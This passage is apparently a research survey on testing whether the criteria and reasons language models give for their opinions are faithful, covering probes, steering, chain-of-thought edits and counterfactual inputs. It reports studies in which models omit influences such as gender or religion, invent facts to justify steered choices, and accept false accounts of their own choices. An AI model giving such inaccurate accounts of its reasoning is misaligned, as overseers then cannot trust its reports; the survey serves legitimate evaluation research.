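| Coarse | achievement (productivity, success, goals, achievement); self-worth (fulfillment, self-esteem); toughness (resilience, determination, hardiness) | free time (work-life balance, leisure, family); well-being (burnout, stress, health, peace of mind, contentment, restfulness) |
| Number of groups | 3 | 2 |

Before grouping, GPT-4 has nine words for hard work and nine against it. It has more considerations against hard work than for it under the strict grouping, and fewer under the coarse grouping. No strict group appears in more than one of the three disagreeing opinions, but the coarse group "well-being" appears in all three. Someone who saw only the coarse grouping might conclude that well-being is GPT-4's main objection to hard work, but that conclusion depends largely on grouping burnout with contentment.

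Najera and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real results. They showed each model the other models' labels and measured how often it kept its own argument, meaning that its new label was in the same group as its old one. GPT-5.4 kept its argument for 60% of comments when the labels were sorted into 66 groups, and for 82.5% when the same labels were sorted into 36.

It makes sense to keep both strict synonym groups and broader classes. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model merges terms only when it is confident they are full synonyms, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. The model then sorts the groups into broader classes, and a final step removes any terms it invented. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) organises 3,307 value labels from conversations with Claude into 266 groups, then 26, then 5. Broad classes such as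 "Practical", one of the top five, are fine for an overview, but experiments need the strict groups because nobody could write a case that removes everything practical.

### Comparing a model's criteria with people's

Hayati and colleagues also compared the models' frequent criteria with human ones. They paid crowd workers to write at least three opinions on each side of a statement, then had GPT-4 extract criteria from those opinions. GPT-4's own criteria overlapped with the human ones by 46% for agreeing opinions and 40% for disagreeing ones. The overlap was 30% and 28% for Llama 3, and 29% and 26% for Mixtral.

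The obvious flaw is that GPT-4 worded the human criteria. If it tends to summarise opinions as "autonomy", it will find autonomy in human opinions and also list it in its own. Hayati and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias, and another of their results suggests it is serious. GPT-4 came out well ahead on overlap, even though Llama 3 was the only model whose own top five included either of the most frequent human criteria, "trust" for agreeing opinions and "personal growth" for disagreeing ones.

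The human opinions are also a doubtful standard. The workers had to argue both sides regardless of what they believed, so their criteria are no better a record of their own reasons than GPT-4's are. Some may have misunderstood the task. For the claim that a child's struggles in school are virtually always the parents' fault, all three human opinions printed under "agree" argue against it.

The same problems affect the count of distinct criteria. Per statement, the human opinions produced 9 to 11 groups on each side and GPT-4's produced about 8, but GPT-4 did the grouping for both. It would be fairer to collect people's own stances and criteria in the format the model uses, and to have a person, or at least a different model, do the grouping. Even if the model's criteria matched people's perfectly, that would not be evidence of faithfulness, since a model that learned from human writing could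 reproduce common human reasons without being influenced by them.

### What to record

Annotator agreement is worth reporting in a form that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each accept 96% of opinions at random, they will agree $0.96^2 + 0.04^2 \approx 92\%$ of the time. An observed agreement of 95% then gives a kappa of only about 0.35. The same calculation for the synonym groups, with 81% accepted and 89% agreement, gives about 0.64. So the support check may have weaker agreement beyond chance than the synonym groups, even though its observed agreement is higher.

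Agreement rates also depend on what counts as agreement. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), annotators picked the main value in each of 1,000 short texts from a list of ten. At least one of two annotators supported the models' label for 95% of the texts, but the two annotators picked the same value for only 62%.

Researchers should also record the share of criteria that only repeat the statement. A program can find exact repeats like "nudist", but a human reader has to find synonyms. Chandak and colleagues automated a similar step for longer text by filtering out sentences worded too much like the case description. The original prompt may encourage repetition, because one of its worked examples lists "rude" as a criterion for agreeing that it's rude to use profanity. Repeating the statement isn't always a failure, since a model might support having privacy simply because it values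 privacy. But such a criterion is very hard to test, because removing privacy from that statement leaves nothing to ask about.

The last figure to record is the share of criteria that are too general to test. GPT-3 gave "circumstances" and "context" as criteria for disagreeing that people should do what they are told, but these would fit almost any disagreement. Huang and colleagues found "helpfulness" in 23% of the conversations they analysed, which makes it a poor guide to any particular answer. One practical test is to have two people separately rewrite the case so that the criterion no longer applies. Both would probably remove "burnout" by describing work that tires nobody, but they wouldn't know what to change to remove "context".

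## Whether the stance was settled before the criteria were written

Hayati and colleagues introduce their prompt under the heading "Think of Your Criteria First before Making Opinions" and justify it by noting that people's values often guide their opinions. But their worked examples put the stance before the criteria, so the written criteria can at most describe what influenced the stance.

Swapping the two fields changes the formula for an opinion to

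$$P(c, s, r \mid q) = P(c \mid q)\; P(s \mid q, c)\; P(r \mid q, c, s)$$

Criteria written before the stance can influence it, but they don't have to. If a model would oppose overwork whatever criteria it had just written, $P(s \mid q, c)$ is the same for every list *c*, and the order makes no difference to the stance.

For some models, the order of the fields doesn't reliably show whether the stance was settled before the criteria were written. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers, may discuss burnout and settle on a stance before it writes the first field. Diffusion language models don't write strictly from left to right, and *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) examines how the order of their output can differ from the order of their reasoning.

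### Reasons given after a choice

People also explain their choices after making them, and they can be badly wrong about their reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a well-known experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they cited differences between the stockings instead. Position was an omitted influence, and the cited differences were criteria without effect, because the pairs were identical.

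Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they confidently explained a choice they had not made. This failure to notice is known as choice blindness. In a later experiment on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes, so opinions seem harder to swap than faces, though people still missed at least half of the changes.

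Wu repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies, and on four of their twenty trials the page that asked for a justification showed the reply they had rejected. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Their justifications for the swapped replies were as long as those for the replies they had chosen, and took as much time to write. Some still described the reply the person had chosen, so a stated reason can reflect the original choice even when its writer has missed the swap.

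Fifteen language models did the same task, except that Wu simply told them they had preferred the other reply and asked them to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false report at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. The models had an advantage over the people because their original answer was still in the conversation. When Wu removed the reasoning from that answer, leaving only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Only four of the fifteen models became clearly worse, and six still caught nearly every false report, although the paper's abstract makes the effect sound general.

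In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 said it preferred one reply because that reply tried to refocus the conversation on practical steps. After Wu presented the other reply as the model's choice, it praised that reply for staying focused and called its original favourite a confusing tangent. These choices did not concern opinions, but "focus" would have been a plausible criterion for choosing either reply.

### What a random draw leaves to explain

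A model's stance can also depend partly on chance. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which one they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. Every run had the same text up to that question, and therefore the same internal state, so the models could not have been recalling a secret choice. When a model picked an option at random and the pick stayed in the conversation, its later answers matched that pick about 99% of the time, and its explanations followed the pick too.

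Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or a later reason for it, as proof that the choice or reason already existed. Readers can easily make the same mistake with criteria-tagged opinions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of agreeing that it's good to be a hard worker. In fifty runs, about thirty will agree and perhaps list "productivity", and about twenty will disagree and perhaps list "burnout". All fifty runs are identical until the model gives its stance. Burnout can't explain why one run disagreed and another agreed, because a random draw decided that. At most, it helps explain why disagreement had a 40% chance.

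This is another reason to test criteria on stances that a model gives in almost every run. For less consistent stances, it is better to explain the share of runs that agree than any single answer.

### Reading a decision before the model explains it

Before a model writes anything, researchers can also look for its decision in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and token. They can do this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as the answer the model is about to give.

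Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for five small models that reasoned step by step and then chose between two answers. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged these over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

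The probe scores a new question by the cosine similarity between the model's activations on that question and *w*. Cox and colleagues measure how well these scores predict the answers using AUC, the probability that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

One of their four tasks used Social-Chem-101, the dataset from which Hayati and colleagues took their social norms. The models had to say whether an action such as "keeping things clean" is appropriate, and the probes predicted the models' answers with AUCs between 0.993 and 0.998. On logic puzzles, the AUCs were only 0.69 to 0.88. The difference makes sense, because reasoning in text helped most models with the puzzles and hardly affected their accuracy on the norms.

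A probe can predict an answer from something the model doesn't use. To check for this, researchers *steer* the model, which means adding a multiple of *w* to its activations while it writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

Adding the steering vector often reversed the models' answers, and more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. In one run, a model had judged "telling on people" inappropriate. After steering, it equated telling on people with whistleblowing and called it commendable because it protects others and maintains integrity. The criterion "integrity" would pass any check against that stated reason, but the added vector changed the answer.

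Cox and colleagues point out that some of the steering effect may have come from the vector acting directly on the final word, because they added it at every token, including the ones where the model wrote its answer. They also tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, and found that the probes were much weaker on three of the four tasks and that steering had almost no effect.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. On both benchmarks, probes predicted whether the models would call a tool, such as a weather service, with AUCs above 0.9 before either model had written any reasoning. With reasoning on, the strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false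 task reversed none.

The models' reasoning usually supported the choice they were steered towards. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but after steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two judge models classified the cases on the same benchmark where steering switched Qwen3-4B to calling a tool. They agreed on 58 cases, and in 53 of those Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

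### A decision that forms late

Not every decision is settled this early. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent. Before the reasoning, their probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 for a classifier that saw only the conversation's text. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976. When they fine-tuned the same model to answer without reasoning, a probe could predict the decision from the prompt with an AUC of 0.997. So the timing depends on the model's training and prompting, as well as on the task.

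Mendi and Bent also probed for the kind of contribution the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition, which is closer to a criterion. This was easiest to detect before the reasoning and became harder to detect as the model wrote. But those early activations had little relation to the kind of contribution the model later gave as its reason, so the model seems to have put the reason together while writing. The match was better after the reasoning, but by then a probe may only be picking up what the model has just written. Anyone who probes for a criterion such as "burnout" should therefore do it before the model writes the stance.

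Only the social norms experiment tests anything close to opinions, and its questions were very easy. A probe might do well on "keeping things clean" just by detecting that the phrase sounds pleasant, so a text-only comparison like Mendi and Bent's would be useful there too. Pradhan and colleagues provide better evidence on contested questions. Their probes could detect whether a request fitted the side a model had picked earlier, and probes trained on one type of conversation or subject area also worked on others. Information about the model's side is evidently available to it in many settings, but this doesn't tell us what led the model to take that side.

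Models therefore probably settle most stances on familiar norms before writing any criteria. The criteria may still be true, because a probe of this kind detects the verdict, and a criterion such as burnout may have contributed to that verdict at an earlier layer. When Cox and colleagues looked up the words that their probe direction for social norms favoured in one model, they got mostly meaningless fragments, along with "benefit" on one side and "warning" and "nightmare" on the other. These words suggest general approval and disapproval, but they don't show what the model approved of or why.

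### Replacing the reasons in the model's own text

An older method is to change what the model has written and see whether its answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) did this by cutting a model's reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that reasoning.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer. Averaged over four tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer at some point in only 32% of queries. It kept its initial choice throughout in 98% of questions about which tool to use, but in only 19% of mathematical questions with a numeric answer. None of the tasks asked for an opinion.

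When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 2% of the answers about social norms changed. Replacing it with reasoning that implied the opposite answer changed between 10% and 38%. So the models didn't need their reasons to reach an answer, but contrary reasons could still override it. If a stance changes when an experimenter plants new criteria, that therefore doesn't prove that the model's own criteria normally influence its stance.

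Planted text affects moral judgements in a similar way. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes replacing a model's earlier answer to a moral question with a planted one, sometimes with a rationale, and then asking again. The model tended to stick to the planted verdict, even when it was one the model rarely gave. The verdict alone produced most of the effect, with the model changing its answer about half as often as it would have in a fresh draw. When the planted text included a rationale, the model changed its answer about 40% as often as in a fresh draw.

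A replacement can also change an answer just by disrupting the format. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning short, many decisions changed, but even more changed when they filled the gap with neutral text of the same length. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions back towards the original ones. The content of the reasoning therefore had some influence, though much less than the cuts alone would suggest.

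### An experiment with four arms

None of these experiments used short criteria, but it is fairly easy to design one that does. It would compare four versions of the same request:

| Arm | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Stance only | The stance |
| Stance first | The stance, then its criteria |
| Criteria first | Its criteria, then the stance |
| Supplied criteria | The stance, after criteria that the experimenter has put in its answer |

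Each arm needs perhaps fifty runs per statement, each in a fresh conversation. The result is the share of runs that agree with the statement. Any written reason should come last or be left out. Reasoning before the answer should be turned off where possible, because the model may otherwise settle both the stance and the criteria during that reasoning.

The stance-only arm should also ask for JSON, because the format itself can change the answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares answers to requests such as "Name a tree" in plain chat and in structured formats. The most common answer across models usually stayed the same. But where a model consistently gave an unusual answer in chat, the format significantly shifted it in 53% of cases, mostly towards other models' answers. An opinion might shift in the same way, and if only the arm with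 criteria used JSON, the experimenter would wrongly attribute the change to the criteria.

These are the main patterns the experiment could produce:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The share that agrees is the same in every arm | The written criteria don't influence the stance, though they may report something that did |
| Stance only differs from stance first | Being asked for criteria changes the stance |
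| Stance first differs from criteria first | Writing the criteria first changes the stance |
| Only supplied criteria change the stance | The model can follow criteria, but its own usually fit a stance it would have taken anyway |
| Supplied criteria and unrelated words change it equally | The disrupted format matters, and the content doesn't |

Overall shares can hide an influence, so it is also worth comparing runs within the criteria-first arm. All of these runs start from the same prompt, and without hidden reasoning the lists of criteria differ only because of random sampling. The sampling works like the random assignment in a drug trial. Imagine that half the lists start with "productivity" and are followed by "agree" 90% of the time, while the other half start with "burnout" and are followed by "agree" 30% of the time. The overall share is

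$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$$

If the arm that asks only for a stance also gives 60%, the two arms look identical even if the written criteria strongly influence individual stances. If every list of criteria starts with "productivity", there is nothing to compare, so the experimenter has to supply the alternatives.

The supplied lists can come from the model's own earlier runs, both those that agreed and those that disagreed, with unrelated words as a control. The lists should go in the model's answer, because in the user's message they would look like a hint. Models are very responsive to users. When Wu suggested that the other reply was much better and asked models to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

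In this arm, the model's written reason is little help in judging whether the assigned value affected its stance. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), models answered political questions after being assigned a moral value, and their brief reasons mostly scored around 4 out of 5 for being grounded in that value. But a model assigned "family" will probably mention family whether or not that value affected its stance.

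Words like "burnout" also strongly suggest the stance. If a model writes "disagree" after "burnout, against", it may only be keeping the text consistent. Words that could support either stance, such as "family" or "security", make a fairer test, provided the experimenter leaves out the "for" and "against" labels.

### How the request itself can change the stance

Any difference beyond chance between the stance-only and stance-first arms must come from the request for criteria. That request is in the prompt from the start, so it can affect the stance even when the criteria come after it.

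*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) examines a different task, in which models selected evidence from a text and explained it in a specified language. Swapping the order of the evidence and explanation fields changed little. The evidence chosen under the two orders had an average overlap of 0.87, where 1 means identical selections. The paper's proposed reason is that the language instruction was in the prompt from the start and affected everything the model wrote, whichever field came first.

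*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a study of support for affordable housing, includes the closest existing experiment to the one proposed here. Three models answered the same 90 sets of prompts with a choice alone, with a choice followed by a brief explanation, and with the explanation first. When the explanation came first, their choices matched those given alone 79.4% of the time for Qwen 2.5 14B, 70.3% for Phi-4 14B and 64.7% for Gemma 3 12B. Some of the mismatches could be ordinary variation between runs, and repeating the choice-only prompts would show how many. Still, up to 35% of these opinions on a real political issue changed. Three keywords would probably change fewer opinions than an explanation does, because they contain less text.

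Reasoning can change a model's decisions much more than that. Without reasoning, the model in Mendi and Bent's experiment chose to speak at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, this fell to 23%, but the share of moments when it wrongly stayed silent rose from 3% to 58%. The version with reasoning is easier to inspect, but its reasons can't explain the other version's decisions, because the two decide differently.

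A request for criteria might have a similar effect on opinions by making the model consider objections it would otherwise have ignored, or favour whichever side is easier to defend in a few words. It could also make the prompt resemble a debating exercise, where both sides are acceptable. Comparing the four arms would reveal such a change, but not which of these explanations was correct.

Wu suggests asking for explicit decision criteria before people or models commit to a preference. This may well produce better-considered judgements, and it suits anyone who wants a model to apply certain criteria. It is less suitable for explaining the opinions a model gives in ordinary use, when nobody asks for criteria, because stating criteria first might lead the model to a stance it wouldn't otherwise take. To explain those opinions, the researcher should ask for the stance first and keep only the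 statements on which the stance-only arm gives the same result. The criteria then at least concern the model's usual stance. To find out whether burnout influenced that stance, the researcher has to change how exhausting the work is and ask again.

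## Testing criteria by changing the facts of the case

A researcher asks a model whether Omar should take a job with sixty-hour weeks. The model answers no and gives "burnout, against" as its only criterion. The researcher then changes the case so that the hours are just as long but the work doesn't tire anyone, and asks again in a fresh conversation. If the model now answers yes, burnout probably influenced its first answer. If it still answers no, burnout may have made no difference.

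The second version is a *counterfactual input*, a copy of the input in which the researcher has changed one or more features. Researchers can also change features that the model didn't name. If Omar becomes Olivia and the answer changes, the criteria left out something that mattered. Each edit has four possible results:

| | The criteria name the feature | The criteria don't name it |
|---|---|---|
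| The edit changes the answer | The criterion passes | Omitted influence |
| The edit doesn't change the answer | Criterion without effect | Nothing is wrong |

This test doesn't require access to the model's activations, and it works whether the model writes its stance or its criteria first. It checks only whether a criterion influenced the stance, so a criterion can pass and still be a poor summary of the reason the model wrote.

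### Hidden hints and swapped genders

Early experiments looked for influences that models left out of their stated reasoning. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added text to prompts that suggested a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their reasoning did not mention it. Turpin and colleagues also took ambiguous questions about two people, written to reveal social stereotypes, and added a little weak evidence about each person. A model could then make a stereotyped choice and cite the evidence as its reason.

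In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited traits, skills and age, but never gender.

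The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. If skills and age had determined the choice, GPT-3.5 would still have preferred candidate B. Instead it chose candidate A, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. In one explanation before the swap, GPT-3.5 had justified choosing B by her problem-solving skills. In one after the swap, it justified choosing A by her greater experience. "Problem-solving" and "experience" would both have been plausible criteria, but they would have omitted the influence of gender.

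### Measuring influence and mention

Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. They call the features of a question its concepts. Let *x* be the question, *C* a concept such as the candidates' genders, *v* its value in the original question, and *V′* the set of other values it could take. The causal effect of the concept is the average change in the model's answers when the value changes:

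$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V'|} \sum_{v' \in V'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{v \to v'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here *Y* is the answer, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. In the nursing example, the swap changed the probabilities of choosing A and B from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.30. If the swap is the only alternative, the effect of gender is

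$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

The second quantity is the effect that the explanations imply. It is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and all its edited versions (the set *V*, which includes *v*):

$$\mathrm{EE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v' \in V} P(C \in E \mid x_{v \to v'})$$

For gender this is 0, because no explanation mentioned it. The faithfulness of the explanations for a question is the correlation between the two quantities across all its concepts:

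$$F(x) = \mathrm{corr}\bigl(\mathrm{CE}(x, \cdot),\ \mathrm{EE}(x, \cdot)\bigr)$$

A score near 1 means the explanations mention the influential concepts most often, and a score near 0 means that how often they mention a concept is unrelated to its influence.

In their experiments, GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and wrote the edited versions, and the tested models answered each version 50 times. A question has only a few concepts, so Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pools information across questions. They tested three models, all now several generations old, on the stereotype questions and on questions from medical licensing exams:

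| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The oldest model scored highest on both, but this may be chance. Each figure comes from only 30 questions, and the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 on social bias runs from 0.42 to 1.00.

One question shows both failures. A low-income man and a rich man are helping with a bake sale; the first asks for help with the measurements, the second double-checks the oven, and the model is asked which of them is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help.

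Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models avoid judgements when a question mentions social identity. The same could easily happen with opinions. A model might decline to take a stance because a statement mentions religion, but say it declined because the issue is complex.

### One figure for both failures

A simpler measure records only whether each edit changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the edit. In a test by Atanasova and colleagues (2023), a program inserted a word into the question and, if the answer changed, checked the explanation for that word. A model could pass this test every time by repeating the whole question. Similarly, a model asked to state its criteria could pass by listing thirty of them.

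*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) fixed this by also counting mentions of words that made no difference, and using the correlation between influence and mention as the score. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, simplified the score so that it needs only the model's written answers. Suppose a researcher makes 100 edits with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
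|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Answer unchanged | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

The correlation for a table like this is

$$\phi = \frac{18 \times 49 - 12 \times 21}{\sqrt{30 \times 70 \times 39 \times 61}} \approx 0.28$$

The 12 unmentioned changes are influences that the explanations omitted, and the 21 mentions in the second row are criteria that had no effect. A perfect explainer would have zeros in both places and score 1. A model that mentioned every edit would have only zeros in the "not mentioned" column. This would make the numerator zero, so the model would get no credit.

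The correlation also depends on how often the edits change the answer. In this example, the model mentions 60% of the edits that changed the answer and 30% of those that didn't. If those rates stayed the same but only 3% of edits changed the answer, the correlation would fall to about 0.11. Changes can be even rarer in practice, since inserting random words changed only 1.4% of Qwen 2.5 72B's answers on one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets. Researchers should therefore report the two rates as well as the correlation.

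Qwen scored better when the prompt asked for concise explanations, because it then mentioned fewer words that had no effect. Shorter lists of criteria would probably score better for the same reason, so it makes sense to score the first criterion alone, then the first two, then all three.

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones were more faithful on every measure. That is encouraging, but the questions were about common sense, where the plausible explanation for a correct answer is usually also the true one. Plausible and true explanations can more easily differ on contested opinions. *The Probabilities Also Matter* reports that example explanations in a prompt can affect faithfulness as much as the choice of model, which is another reason to leave worked examples out.

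### Training models to mention what influenced them

A program can calculate this score without human judges, so the score can also be used to train models. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026) with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted either a random word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into prompts. They rewarded the models for mentioning an insertion that had changed the answer and for leaving out one that hadn't.

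The correlation between influence and mention was near zero before training. After training, it rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen with random words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 with hints. It reached as much as 0.69 on datasets not used in training.

They also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models improved a lot at this, but still didn't mention the influences in their explanations. So an explanation can omit an influence that the model can identify. The improvement doesn't prove that the models observe their own reasoning, because they could have learned which kinds of insertion usually change their answers.

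Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. Llama trained on random words reached only 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed even less transfer. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations. Cheah and colleagues used the original models' answers to decide which insertions mattered, so part of the gain may come from the trained models' answers drifting towards those labels. This training seems unlikely to make criteria for opinions faithful, since a value like autonomy is much harder to trace than an inserted word.

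### Searching for omitted influences

All of these tests require someone to choose which features to change. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice. A language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. It also writes instructions for adding each attribute to a case and for removing it. The method drops any attribute that the tested model cites in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.

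The program then asks the model about both versions of many cases and collects the pairs in which its decisions differ. If an attribute has no influence, the model should approve only the first version about as often as it approves only the second. The program reports the attribute if one of these outcomes is significantly more common than the other and the model cites the attribute in at most 30% of its answers to those pairs.

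Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Claude rejected one because of its debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio, so "debt" could have appeared in the criteria for both decisions.

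The 12.4% may be somewhat unfair to Claude, because some decisions would probably have flipped after any small change to the text, and Claude was right not to cite religion in those cases. The 3.7-point difference is stronger evidence, because random flips should go in both directions about equally often.

The search also found effects of gender, race, English proficiency and formal writing. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race effects favoured minority applicants. To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain attributes and either hide or state those preferences. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly left out all 40 that the model stated. But it can find only attributes that the first model suggests, and an auditor still has to decide which omissions are a problem.

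### Testing the criteria a model does name

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) ran the experiment closest to one-word criteria. Models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The models also named the attribute that mattered most, in answers such as "A. Safety".

To find out which attribute mattered most in practice, Freedman and Toni fitted a simple equation to each model's choices on 400 problems:

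$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{1 - P(A)} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is how many levels better option A is on attribute *f*, and $\beta_f$ is the weight that the model's choices imply for that attribute. Suppose the weight is 2.0 for efficacy and 1.2 for safety. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 2.0 and safety contributes 2.4, so safety is the main driver of this choice despite its lower weight.

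On new problems, the equation predicted 80% of the models' choices. The models named the main driver of their choice 61% of the time. That 61% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could often guess right by naming any attribute on which its chosen option was better. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute such as packaging symmetry.

The equation could be wrong about what drove a choice, so Freedman and Toni also changed some of the problems by removing attributes or giving both options a medium rating on them. They again report that, overall, the choices depend systematically on the attributes, but the attribute a model names only partly indicates which one drives its choice. A list of three ranked criteria might include the main driver more often than an answer that names only one.

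When a criterion refers to something missing from the case, the researcher can also add it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B short profiles of six films and asked which film's director had died later. Llama's stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010, Llama switched to that film. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

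Rastogi repeated this in about 380 cases with three models. In 25 cases, adding the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate and adding the unrelated sentence didn't. The reverse happened in 7, giving an odds ratio of 3.57. In the remaining nine-tenths of cases, the two sentences had the same result. With a second set of three models, the counts were 10 and 6, a ratio of 1.67, which is too uncertain to confirm the effect or rule it out.

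Even the positive result may not be entirely due to the sentences' content. The two kinds of sentence differed in fluency, and the effect was weaker where they were most alike. In another run, an unrelated sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the runner-up's profile than when he added it to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. Any edit to the runner-up's profile may therefore have some effect.

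Some stated reasons are wrong about the case. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. Researchers should check that the stated criteria are true of the case before changing its facts to test them.

### Turning a statement into cases

These experiments all used cases with facts that a researcher can change, which a bare statement such as "People should do what they are told" lacks. A researcher can add a qualification, such as "even when the order is dangerous", but the word "even" hints at an answer. Autonomy is also a value, which can't be deleted from a sentence, so a researcher can only change the facts that make it relevant.

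*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) applies a similar method to moral rules. In one dilemma, which tests the rule "Do not kill", killing a gang's leader is the only way to save some hostages. Variations replace the hostages with "your family", spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, or describe the victims' suffering, but the two possible actions stay the same. Across 22 models, most variations made breaking the rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely.

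The same approach works for criteria if the written reason makes clear what they refer to. Imagine that a model disagrees with "People should do what they are told" and gives the criteria "autonomy, against" and "safety, against". Its reason is that adults should run their own lives and that some orders are dangerous. Autonomy then depends on whether an order concerns the person's own life, and safety on whether following it is dangerous. A case can include both:

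> Nina drives a van for a bakery. The owner tells her to take the mountain road home after work. The road is icy today. Should Nina do what the owner tells her? Answer yes or no.

To make autonomy less relevant, the researcher replaces "home after work" with "on her deliveries". To make safety less relevant, the researcher replaces "icy" with "clear". The two changes give four versions. Suppose the model answers no in these shares of runs (the figures are invented):

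| | Home after work | On her deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Icy road | 98% | 95% |
| Clear road | 60% | 10% |

Changing whose business the journey is makes a difference of only 3 points on the icy road, but 50 on the clear road. A researcher who tested only the icy road would wrongly conclude that autonomy had no effect, because the ice alone was enough to produce a "no". Changing the criteria together as well as separately helps avoid this mistake.

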